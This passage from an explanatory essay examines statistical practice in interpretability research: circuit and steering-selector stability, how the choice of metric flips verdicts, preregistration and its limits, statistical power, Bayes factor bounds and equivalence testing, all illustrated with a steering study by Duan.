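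Méloux and colleagues tested the method's stability on three tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by picking prompts at random from the original set with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in every one. They then compared pairs of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

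J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average index was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. The researchers tentatively propose requiring an average index of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. The index counts every edge equally, so the important edges could be stable even when the others change.

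The choice of method can matter even more than the sample. In one task, the model has to complete a year with a later one. For the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, which took medians instead of sums and used a different replacement signal, found 10 edges, and the reported Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that only three of them were among the 28. The two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. If both circuits also did equally well on new prompts, a held-out test could not show which of them, if either, the model uses.

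Better estimation removes some of the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the method weights its gradients. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more. But they also found that a model can use different circuits for differently worded versions of one task. In GPT-2-small's verb-agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits were similar within each group but had almost no overlap across groups. A held-out test on new sentences from the same templates would not show whether a circuit works for other wordings.

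The effect of wording looks smaller in the data of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. However, they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task. They also averaged over many prompts to get each circuit, which may hide differences between wordings, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts.

A researcher who uses the held-out data only once, with suitable controls, can still look at the results for every outcome, including stability and collateral, before deciding which of them the study was meant to test.

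## Why the axes and the decision rule are fixed in advance

Duan based each verdict on absolute stability and collateral count per effect, but published p-values for all eleven outcomes. Readers can therefore apply the same rule to other measures of the two axes, and doing so changes several verdicts.

### How a verdict can turn on the metric

Each row of the table below replaces one of Duan's two metrics with a close alternative and keeps the other. "Movement" is the overall size of the change in the panel features' activations, not the number of features that changed. The alternative verdicts come from applying the decision rule to the published p-values, and Duan does not report them.

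| Model and selector | Metric in the rule | p | Alternative metric | p | Change in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, geometry only | absolute stability | 0.846 | signed stability | 0.00074 | weak to partial |
| Llama (128,000 features), full no-magnitude | absolute stability | 0.081 | signed stability | 0.034 | weak to partial |
| Pythia, direct-logit only | count per effect | 0.420 | movement per effect | 0.002 | partial to strong |
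| Pythia, geometry only | count per effect | 0.122 | count | 0.029 | partial to strong |
| Gemma, full no-magnitude | count per effect | 0.0018 | movement per effect | 0.099 | partial to weak |

These rows are a selection, and not every verdict is so fragile. GPT-2's stays strong with any of these alternatives.

In Gemma, the features that the geometry-only selector predicted to be clean were slightly less stable than the messy ones on the absolute measure (0.196 against 0.212) but more stable on the signed one (0.101 against 0.082). Only the signed measure penalises reversed effects, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to push a model towards a particular behaviour. The absolute measure suits someone who only wants to know whether a feature moves the output along a single line, in either direction. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the two measures gave the same group averages to three decimal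 places, so a researcher who had tried both there would have had no reason to expect the choice to matter in Gemma.

From the same Pythia experiment, a researcher could truthfully report that the direct-logit selector increases collateral, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on the measure. Steering the features that the selector predicted to be clean disturbed more panel features than steering those it predicted to be messy (26.9 against 22.6, p = 0.00039). But steering the clean group also changed the output more, and dividing the count by the size of that effect nearly removes the difference (0.708 against 0.694). Total movement was about the same in both groups, so dividing it by the effect makes the clean group look significantly better.

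All of these metrics are defensible, and the field has no standard for choosing among them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that interpretability lacks objective measures of quality and has no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation is complete or generalizes. *MIB* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for interpretability methods, similarly criticizes ad hoc evaluations. The lack of a standard can also cause problems across studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their inconsistent methods made them impossible to compare.

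Two of Duan's eleven outcomes measure stability, and five measure downstream disturbance. A selector that has no effect on any of these seven can still have up to a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of reaching p < 0.05 on at least one. The chance is lower when the measures are closely related, as several of these are. So if a researcher chooses the metric after seeing the results, neither the researcher nor the reader knows the false-positive rate.

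A researcher who sees the results before choosing the decision rule can also choose a more lenient one. Suppose a selector is useless, the two axes are independent, and each axis has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. Both axes will show one in 0.06% of studies, and at least one axis will in 4.9%. A useless selector is therefore about 80 times as likely to pass if the rule requires improvement on only one axis instead of both.

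### What a plan should contain

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, describes preregistration as time-stamped documentation of a study's planned hypotheses, methods and analyses. Its usual purpose is to separate confirmatory analyses, which test a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for claims to test later. Rubin objects that this distinction has no agreed formal definition. A steering study can still use a practical definition, in which an analysis is confirmatory if the researcher could have written its code, including the line that prints the verdict, before steering any held-out feature.

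To write that code, the researcher first has to choose an *estimand*, the quantity the study should estimate. For a selector, it might be the probability that a random predicted-clean feature steers more consistently than a random control feature, in a given model and on a given kind of text. The metric is the formula that turns "more consistently" into a number. Writing down the estimand and the metric separately exposes mismatches, such as choosing absolute stability when "consistently" means pushing the output the same way in every context. The metric also includes settings such as the steering strength, the layer and the threshold of 0.05. In the first stage, Duan recorded 180 outcome variables for each of the first three models by combining formulas with different steering rules and types of passage.

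The plan also has to name the groups being compared and the expected direction of the difference. Duan compared predicted-clean with predicted-messy features, which is the easiest difference to detect. But someone choosing features to steer usually wants to know whether the selector beats random choice. Against the random controls, GPT-2's predicted-clean features were significantly more stable (p = 0.004) but not significantly lower in collateral per effect (p = 0.082), so with that comparison the study's only strong verdict would have been partial. The plan must also name the unit of analysis, which for a claim about a selector is the feature, not the passage.

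The statistical test needs a threshold and a smallest effect that matters. The predicted-clean group's average collateral was 26% lower than the messy group's in Llama, 13% lower in GPT-2 and 4% lower in Gemma, and all three differences were significant. If Duan had required a reduction of at least 10%, Gemma would have failed. There may be good reasons to require 10%, but a researcher who picks that figure after seeing these results is deciding whether Gemma passes.

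The smallest effect that matters also determines how many features the study needs. The researcher has to fix that number in advance too, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant produces extra false positives. With five equally spaced checks at p < 0.05, a useless selector passes about 14% of the time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that researchers may monitor interpretability experiments while they run, or steer them towards suspected failures, and then report a single number that doesn't reflect this. The paper proposes "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold whenever the researcher stops. These methods usually need more data than a fixed-size test to detect the same effect.

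A researcher who runs several tests also has to say which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons, and which correction to use. In GPT-2, the collateral result remains significant under one of the two corrections Duan applied to the eight main tests but not under the other.

The plan should give a verdict for every possible outcome, including unwelcome ones. On each axis, the clean group can be significantly better, significantly worse or neither, which makes nine combinations for two axes. Duan's three labels do not cover a selector that improves stability but worsens collateral. The direct-logit selector did this in Pythia if collateral is measured as the raw count.

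The researcher should say how to handle departures from the plan. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a pre-registered study of the language model Mamba-2, added two experiments as dated amendments before running them and labelled the controls added during revision as post hoc.

Plans written in prose can still be ambiguous, as Duan's two wordings of the verdict rule were. Rubin reports a proposal by Lakens and DeBruine that researchers should ideally register machine-readable code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically. *CONFIRM* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that analyse brain scans. The agent has to turn a research question into a machine-readable plan before it fits any model. Fixed scripts then carry out the plan and repeat the analysis under the alternative choices listed in it. For steering, the alternatives could be signed and absolute stability, so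 that a result that holds under both does not depend on which one the researcher preferred.

### A specimen plan

The following plan is for an invented study of one selector in Llama-3.1-8B. Another researcher could defend different choices at almost every line.

1. **Estimand.** The probability that a random predicted-clean feature beats a random control feature, separately for stability and for collateral. A useless selector gives 50%.
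2. **Metrics.** Signed stability, and the number of panel features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the steering effect. Steer at α = 1.0 on the last token, at layer 16, and read the panel at layer 20.
3. **Direction.** The selector should raise stability and lower collateral per effect.
4. **Groups.** Draw 520 features at random from those not used to fit the selector. The 52 with the best predicted scores are the clean group. Draw 52 controls at random from the rest.
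5. **Unit of analysis.** The feature. Average each feature's results over the same 256 new passages before testing.
6. **Test.** A two-sided Mann–Whitney test on each axis, with a threshold of p < 0.025.
7. **Smallest effect that matters.** The clean feature wins in 70% of pairs. If an axis is not significant and its 97.5% confidence interval lies entirely below 70%, conclude that the selector has no useful benefit on that axis. If the interval reaches 70%, call the axis inconclusive.
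8. **Family of tests.** These two tests only. Label every other comparison exploratory.
9. **Stopping.** Compute no group comparison until the model has run on every feature and passage.
10. **Deviations.** If a run crashes, repeat it with the same settings. Date and explain any other change, and report the result of the original analysis beside the new one.

The verdict then follows from a grid:

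| | Collateral better | Collateral not significant | Collateral worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stability better** | strong | partial (stability) | trade-off |
| **Stability not significant** | partial (collateral) | weak | harmful |
| **Stability worse** | trade-off | harmful | harmful |

The threshold of 0.025 keeps the chance of any false positive across the two tests to at most 5%. The group size comes from a standard approximation for the Mann–Whitney test with equal groups, where N is the total number of features, P is the smallest effect that matters, and the z values come from the normal distribution:

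N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z_power)² / (3(P − ½)²) = (2.24 + 1.28)² / (3 × 0.2²) ≈ 103

Here α is the significance threshold, not the steering strength, and 1.28 corresponds to 90% power. Rounding up gives 52 features in each group. If the selector truly wins 70% of pairs on both axes and the axes are independent, the chance of a strong verdict is about 0.9², or 81%.

A metric fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, notes that commonly reported metrics do not test the assumptions behind those claims. It recommends that researchers say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or an association, list their assumptions in a numbered section, and give for each core assumption a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. The specimen plan assumes, for example, that a change in the panel of SAE features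 reflects a side effect that users would care about. A researcher could check this by having people rate the steered text, after stating in advance how weak a correlation between the ratings and the collateral score would undermine the assumption.

### Proving when the plan was written

A plan protects readers only if they can tell that it came before the results. Researchers record plans in several ways, which give outsiders very different amounts of evidence:

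| Record | What it shows an outsider | How a researcher could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Private note | Nothing | Write or edit it after seeing the results |
| Git commit on the researcher's own computer | The claimed order of the versions | Rewrite the history with false dates |
| Hashed file | That the file is unchanged since someone else received the hash | Hash several plans and reveal only the one that worked |
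| Third-party registry | The plan's content and date | Run the experiment before registering |

A private note is still useful to an honest researcher, because people misremember what they expected once they know the answer.

Git is a program for tracking changes to files. It gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier computed from the files and the previous commit, so nobody can alter an old plan without changing every later identifier. But the date comes from the researcher's computer, and a researcher who has not yet shared the files can rebuild the history with any dates. A commit is much better evidence of when the plan was written if the researcher sends it to a public host or an archive such as Software Heritage before the experiment, because someone else then holds a dated copy.

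A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A researcher can therefore publish the hash now and the plan later, which hides the idea from competitors at first but still proves that the plan has not changed. But the hash contains no date, so someone else has to receive it before the experiment.

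*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, acknowledges this limit. Its researchers wrote each prediction and its judging criteria to a file before collecting the data, and recorded the file's timestamp and hash in their own repository. They call these "local records, not a third-party registry" and list the predictions they did not register.

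*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how rankings of prediction models depend on evaluation choices, dates its plan to 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and lists later changes with their dates. It also discloses that the researchers had completed three of the thirteen training runs in one experiment before freezing the plan. Without that disclosure, readers could have assumed that all thirteen came after the plan.

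Even with a registry, readers cannot tell whether the researcher had already run the experiment before registering the plan. In a clinical trial, recruitment and treatment leave records at hospitals, so outsiders can check when data collection began. But a steering experiment may take one person an afternoon on a rented computer. The most convincing test data are therefore those that could not have existed when the researcher registered the plan, such as results from a model that another organisation released later.

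### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from comparing studies with and without it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Before trials had to register their main outcome publicly, most reported a significant benefit on it. Afterwards, very few did. We would expect this drop if earlier researchers had often picked a favourable outcome after seeing the results. But the trials were not randomly assigned to register, and routine heart care also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add further benefit.

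Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Almost all the ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, but fewer than half of the Registered Reports did. The gap may overstate the effect of fixing the analysis, because Registered Reports also stop journals from rejecting null results. Researchers may also choose the format to test riskier hypotheses or to repeat findings they already doubt. Badly designed studies could also produce fewer positive results, so a lower rate is not good in itself.

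Neither comparison measures how much a dated plan alone would change interpretability research. Selective publication could be as large a problem there as flexible analysis, and registering a plan does not oblige anyone to publish the outcome.

Researchers also often depart from their plans. Rubin collects estimates of how many preregistered studies contain at least one deviation:

| Field | Studies with at least one deviation | Sample |
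|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 59% and 93%, in separate reviews | 98 and 27 studies |
| Neuroscience | 84% | 92 articles |
| Exercise trials in cancer patients | 87% | 31 trials |
| Gambling research | 65%, counting only undisclosed deviations | 20 studies |

In a further review of 1,113 mainly clinical trials, between 41% and 75% had at least one discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. These figures do not show how many deviations affected a conclusion. Some researchers will have disclosed a harmless correction, while others may have replaced the main outcome. Readers can only tell which happened by comparing the article with the plan, so registration does little good if nobody does this.

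### Predict–Intervene–Validate

Preregistration is still uncommon in interpretability, and one proposal from 2026 would make it part of a standard procedure. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, divides the testing of a claimed mechanism into three stages:

- **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers the criterion for judging it before generating the test data, and tests it blind on new models.
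- **Intervene.** The researcher changes the mechanism inside the network, with controls and several strengths of intervention, and reports effect sizes and confounds.
- **Validate.** The researcher checks whether the claim holds under different conditions without retuning any settings.

Bugaud demonstrated the procedure on Elman networks, a simple early kind of recurrent network, in which some internal dimensions do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. At the threshold registered in advance, 97.8% of the cases flagged as positive were correct, and the prediction identified 92.0% of all positive cases. The interventions broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

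The most persuasive result is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance, because a procedure that passed nearly every idea would be useless as a filter. But this is a demonstration by the procedure's inventor on small networks, which researchers can train by the hundred. Training 300 fresh copies of Llama-3.1-8B to test one claim would be impractical. For a large model, the new cases would usually have to be features or prompts, which support a narrower conclusion than new models do.

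Duan's study has the elements of the first two stages, except for the registered criterion. It does not include the third stage, which would apply the regression from one model unchanged to another. Bugaud also gives sample-size guidelines for each stage and offers the framework as a checklist for interpretability papers and as a software package.

### Whether preregistration helps readers judge a test

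Rubin argues that preregistration often doesn't do what its defenders claim. The psychologist Daniël Lakens says it lets others judge how *severe* a test was, meaning how capable the test was of proving the prediction wrong. Rubin's reply depends on the definition of severity.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Severity depends on everything the researcher did, including unreported analyses. Suppose a researcher runs three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the significant one. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so the minimum severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86. A registered plan that lists all three tests lets readers see that two of them went unreported, and Rubin accepts that preregistration helps in such a case.

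Karl Popper measured severity differently, by comparing how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis:

severity = p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

Here e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. The formula does not depend on when the researcher thought of h or how many other analyses they tried. On this view, critics can evaluate a published hypothesis and its evidence without seeing a plan, so Rubin concludes that preregistration adds nothing to the evaluation.

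When Popper's formula is applied to steering, however, the result depends heavily on how the researcher describes the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis gives a 90% chance of a significant reduction in collateral per effect, and background knowledge gives no reason to expect one, so the chance without the hypothesis is 2.5%. The severity is 0.9/0.025 = 36. If the evidence is instead that at least one of eleven independent outcomes improved significantly, its probability without the hypothesis is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%, and the severity cannot exceed about 4. Readers who see only the successful outcome cannot tell which description is fairer, but they can see the other ten in a complete table like Duan's, even without registration. Registration adds evidence about which outcome the researcher singled out beforehand, and Popper's followers disagree with Mayo's about whether that matters.

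In the other argument, Rubin accepts Mayo's definition but objects to plans that researchers may change. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, finds that the groups have unequal spread, and sensibly switches to Welch's version. Mayo's definition requires readers to imagine repeating the whole procedure on many samples. Other samples would have raised other problems and led to other changes, so nobody knows how many tests the procedure contains or what its error rate is. Rubin concludes that a plan open to such changes is no better than having no plan, even if the researcher changes nothing.

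Lakens had already proposed an answer in 2024, which was for other researchers to consider which alternative analyses would have been defensible and check their results. Rubin responds that this overlooks how the analysis would have changed if the sample had been different. He acknowledges that Mayo, who commented on a draft of his article, does not agree with all of it.

Rubin is right that the error rate becomes unknown when a plan can change, but a changeable plan can still be more informative than no plan. When the groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's tests use the same statistic and usually give nearly the same p-value, so switching between them can add few false positives. By contrast, switching from absolute to signed stability moved Gemma's p-value from 0.846 to 0.00074. A dated plan lets readers see which kind of change the researcher made and what the original analysis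 would have shown. If the researcher lists the likely problems and the response to each in advance, the number of possible analyses is known again.

Steering studies can also follow a fixed plan more easily than most studies. Rubin accepts that fixed plans suit settings such as industrial quality control, where people understand their procedure well enough to expect no surprises. Steering has no participants who might drop out, and a researcher can rehearse the entire analysis on the features used to fit the selector before using the held-out ones. Most surprises should appear in the rehearsal, when the plan can still change without compromising the held-out test.

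Rubin's warning about commitment is harder to answer. Researchers may become attached to a method they have registered and ignore good criticism or miss a better analysis. Suppose a researcher registers absolute stability and only later notices that it rewards reversed effects. The researcher should keep the registered verdict, report the signed result beside it as exploratory, and register the signed measure for the next study.

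## When a selector moves in the expected direction without reaching significance

Duan ran the held-out test on Llama-3.1-8B twice. The first run used a dictionary of 32,000 features and earned a partial verdict. For the second, Duan switched to a dictionary of 128,000 features from the same family and kept the model, layers, text source and steering strength the same. The main selector, the full no-magnitude set, now did better on both axes, but not significantly on either:

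| Measure | Predicted clean | Predicted messy | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute stability | 0.260 | 0.222 | +0.038 | 0.081 |
| Collateral per effect | 0.248 | 0.293 | −0.046 | 0.088 |
| Signed stability (not in the rule) | 0.255 | 0.211 | +0.044 | 0.034 |
| Size of the steering effect (not in the rule) | 13.8 | 13.0 | +0.8 | 0.252 |

Under the decision rule, this result counts as weak. A useless selector would usually get the same verdict, but so would many useful ones if the study were too small.

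Duan does not state the group size for this run. If the protocol was unchanged, each group had 25 features, and the p-values support this. The Mann–Whitney test counts pairs of features, so groups of 25 can produce only certain p-values. Near 0.08, the possible values are 0.077, 0.081, 0.084 and 0.088. Under the usual normal approximation, groups of 25 can produce all fifteen p-values that Duan lists for the run, while groups of 24, 26, 30 or 32 cannot.

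The pair counts can also be calculated from the p-values. The clean feature was more stable in 403 of the 625 clean-messy pairs and had lower collateral in 401, about 64% each. A selector that did no better than chance would average 312.5, and a count of 415 would have been significant.

### Other analyses of the same data

The verdict rests on absolute stability because Duan had named it as the primary measure, even though the selector missed significance on it by only 12 pairs. Switching to signed stability after this near miss would give p = 0.034 and change the verdict to partial. The signed result probably adds little evidence, since the two measures gave similar averages in this run.

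Choosing the better of two closely related tests raises the false positive rate only slightly. If their correlation is 0.9, a useless selector reaches significance on at least one of them about 7% of the time instead of 5%. But Duan published five measures for each of three selectors in this run, so a reader looking for a low p-value can choose from fifteen. Even if signed stability is the better measure for practical steering, it should be specified in the next study's rule and cannot change this verdict.

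Duan's rule uses two-sided tests. Switching to one-sided tests is even more tempting, because the selector predicts a direction, and it would halve the two p-values to 0.040 and 0.044, making the verdict strong. But a researcher who switches to a one-sided test when the results point the right way, and would still report a significant two-sided result in the wrong direction, has a false-positive rate of 7.5% on each axis. The same data can lead to any of the three verdicts, depending on choices that would all have been defensible beforehand.

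### What 25 features per group can detect

An interval describes the result better than the verdict does. Duan does not publish one, but the p-value implies an approximate one. A two-sided p of 0.081 means that the difference is about 1.75 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.038/1.75, or about 0.022. The 95% interval for stability is then

0.038 ± 1.96 × 0.022, or about −0.005 to +0.081

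The same calculation for collateral gives −0.099 to +0.007. These intervals are rough because the calculation treats the p-value of a rank test as if it came from a comparison of averages. Relative to the messy group, the intervals range from 2% less stability to 36% more, and from 34% less collateral to 2% more. The data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

They are also compatible with the first run. With the wider dictionary, the main selector's reduction in collateral shrank from 0.072 to 0.046, a change of 0.026 with a standard error of about 0.033, which is well within chance. The comparison is also loose, because each run measured collateral on a panel from its own dictionary. These figures give little support to Duan's conclusion that the benefit of screening becomes "less stable" with the wider dictionary, although the verdict did drop from partial to weak.

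To see what the study could have detected, it helps to express the difference in standard deviations of the scores within a group. The observed differences were both about 0.5 on this scale. The table below assumes normally distributed scores and a two-sided Mann–Whitney test at p < 0.05:

| True difference (standard deviations) | Pairs in which the clean feature wins | Power with 25 per group | Features per group for 80% power | Average exaggeration when significant |
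|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 18% | 183 | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 64% | 41% | 66 | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 71% | 79% | 26 | 1.1 times |
| 1.0 | 76% | 93% | 17 | 1.0 times |

With 25 features per group, the test detects large differences fairly reliably but misses a difference of 0.5 standard deviations more than half the time. A strong verdict is even harder to reach because it requires success on both axes. If a selector truly improves both axes by 0.5 standard deviations and the axes are independent, it will receive a strong verdict about 17% of the time and a weak one about 35% of the time.

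A useless selector gets a weak verdict about 90% of the time, so a reader who knows only the verdict should lean towards thinking the selector is useless. If both differences are also in the predicted direction, with p-values below 0.1, the reader should instead lean towards thinking it is useful.

### Why "trending towards significance" misleads

Duan writes that the selector "trends in the expected direction" without reaching significance. This accurately describes which group did better. Many researchers go further and write that a result is trending towards significance, which implies that a little more data would have brought the p-value below 0.05.

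Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014), in *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, calculated how often that would happen. They combined the uncertainty about the true effect with the sampling error of the new data, and assumed no prior preference for any effect size within a wide range. For a result with p = 0.08, these are the chances that the p-value gets worse when the researcher adds data:

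| Extra data | Chance that p rises above 0.08 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 100% | 23% |
| 1,000% | 10% |

A short formula reproduces these figures. If the original result is z standard errors from zero and the researcher adds a fraction f of new data, the chance is

Φ(−z(√(1 + f) − 1)/√f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When f is small, the new data are few and noisy, so they move the p-value almost at random. Adding five features to each of Duan's groups would have made the stability result less significant about 35% of the time, and would have left it above 0.05 slightly more than half the time.

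The same instability affects results just below the threshold. Wood and colleagues found that if a study with p = 0.05 doubles in size, the result has a 21% chance of becoming non-significant. In the first Llama run, the geometry-only selector received a partial verdict with a collateral p-value of 0.040, while in the second run, the main selector's collateral p-value of 0.088 contributed to a weak verdict. Judging by the p-values, the evidence differs less between these two results than the labels suggest.

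### The chance of a successful repeat

If Duan repeated the run with new features and the true effect on stability equaled the observed one, the new estimate would average 1.75 standard errors above zero. It would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the chance of that is Φ(1.75 − 1.96), or about 41%. The method of Wood and colleagues, which allows for the true effect being larger or smaller than the estimate, gives about 44%.

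The true effect could easily be smaller than the estimate. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, reviewed large replication projects in fields including psychology, economics and cancer biology. Roughly half of the effects were significant in the same direction when retested, and they were typically about half their original size. If Duan's true effect were half the estimate, the chance of a significant result in a repeat would fall to about 14%. But those projects mostly repeated published positive findings, which tend to be inflated because journals prefer significant results. Duan published this result even though it was weak, so there is less reason to expect it to shrink that much.

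The 41% is also the power of the test if the true effect equals the observed one. Researchers sometimes use this "observed power" to blame a non-significant result on a small sample. But observed power is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value always gives a lower observed power. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that researchers often use such calculations as "an alibi to explain away" non-significant findings. They recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the study.

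The first Llama run provides such a figure. In that run, the main selector reduced collateral by 0.072. If the true reduction were the same in the wider dictionary, the second run, with a standard error of about 0.027, would have had about a 76% chance of detecting it. The selector improved stability by only 0.009 in the first run, and the second run had about a 7% chance of detecting an improvement that small. A small sample is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the stability result than for the collateral result.

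Steering more features is the obvious next step and takes little effort, but checking the result repeatedly produces extra false positives. Ellis lists extending data collection in the hope of reaching a desired conclusion among questionable research practices. To avoid the extra false positives, the researcher can test the new features on their own or plan the second look in advance with a stricter threshold.

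### How much evidence a p-value of 0.08 provides

Jakobsen, Gluud and colleagues (2014) point out in *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance* that a p-value does not reflect how probable the result would be if there were an effect. A result that is improbable without an effect can be almost as improbable with one, in which case it is weak evidence for the effect. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none.

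Its exact value depends on how large an effect the researcher expected, but there is a convenient upper bound. Without an effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere. With an effect, small p-values become more common. A simple family of curves with this shape has the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ piles up more p-values near zero. For an observed p below about 0.37, the curve that favours an effect most has ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting this value gives

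maximum Bayes factor = 1/(−e · p · ln p)

For p = 0.081, the bound is about 1.8. Someone who thought beforehand that the selector had a 50% chance of improving stability should raise that to at most 64%. A result that just reaches significance is not much stronger evidence, since the bound for p = 0.05 is about 2.5. For the collateral result in the first Llama run, where p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 300.

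The bound covers only alternatives in this family. The hypothesis that best fits the stability result is that the true effect equals the observed one, which makes the data e^(z²/2), or about 4.6, times as probable as no effect does. But nobody proposed that value beforehand, and a hypothesis that spreads probability over a range of effects must fit the data less well.

### Why a significant result could have been more misleading

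If this study had reached significance at the 0.05 level, its estimate would probably have been too high, because the sample was so small. The standard error for stability was about 0.022, so a difference had to be at least 0.043 to be significant. If the true improvement were 0.02, every significant estimate in the expected direction would be more than twice the true value.

Gelman and Carlin quantify this in two ways. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, and the *Type S error rate* is the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors below about 10%. The last column of the power table gives the exaggeration ratio for groups of 25 features.

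Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with p = 0.015. Known influences on the sex ratio rarely shift it by more than 2 or 3 points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference to be well under 1. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from a study of that size would overestimate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. The study had nearly 3,000 participants, so even a sample that large can be too small when the effect is small.

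These calculations depend heavily on the assumed true effect, and statisticians disagree about how useful they are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he would not typically use them himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising because the original article recommends performing such calculations both before and after a study. The calculations still explain why it matters that Duan published the weak result. Selecting estimates for significance exaggerates the effect, and a researcher who reports an estimate whatever its p-value avoids that selection. If researchers published only their significant steering results, the average published effect would be too large even if every study had followed its plan.

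### Testing both axes together

Duan's rule tests each axis separately, so it takes no account of the fact that both just missed significance in the predicted direction. Stouffer's method combines them by adding the two z values and dividing by the standard deviation of their sum:

z = (1.75 + 1.71)/√(2 + 2r)

Here r is the correlation between the two test statistics when there is no effect. It is roughly the correlation, across features, between being stable and having low collateral. The combined result depends strongly on r:

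| Correlation r | Combined z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.046 |
| 0.55 | 1.96 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.084 |

Duan does not report this correlation for the features in the second run. It could well be positive. For example, a feature with a larger steering effect will have lower collateral per effect if it disturbs the same number of features, and its effect may also be more consistent. The clean group's effects were slightly but not significantly larger. The combined evidence is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence from either axis alone, but nobody can say how much stronger without each feature's scores.

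A combined test would have been a natural choice for this study because Duan trained the selector to predict Q, the composite of the two axes. The most direct test is therefore whether the predicted-clean features have higher Q on new passages. The combined test would also have more power. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations on each of two independent axes, it detects the difference about 69% of the time, compared with 41% for either axis alone.

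But Duan's rule did not include a combined test, so any such result is exploratory. Methods for combining two p-values also disagree here. If the axes are independent, Stouffer's method gives 0.015, while Fisher's method, which multiplies the two-sided p-values, gives 0.042. Doubling the smaller p-value to correct for two tests gives 0.16. Anyone choosing a method now would already know which one gives the most favorable result.

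Even a planned combined test could not have justified a strong verdict under Duan's rule. A significant result would be evidence that the selector improves something, but it would not show which axis had improved.

### "Not shown" and "shown to be negligible"

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a weak result that the selector does not work. That conclusion requires ruling out effects large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a method for this called two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses bounds on either side of zero that enclose every effect too small to matter, then tests whether the effect is significantly above the lower bound and significantly below the upper one. If both tests are significant, the researcher can treat the effect as negligible. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

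An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. Suppose that a change in collateral of less than 10% is too small to matter. Duan's results then provide an example of each:

| Model and selector | 90% interval for the change in collateral | Significant? | Within ±10%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (32,000 features), full no-magnitude | −37% to −15% | yes | no | a reduction large enough to matter |
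| Gemma, full no-magnitude | −6% to −2% | yes | yes | a real but negligible reduction |
| Gemma, geometry only | −2% to +0.4% | no | yes | negligible |
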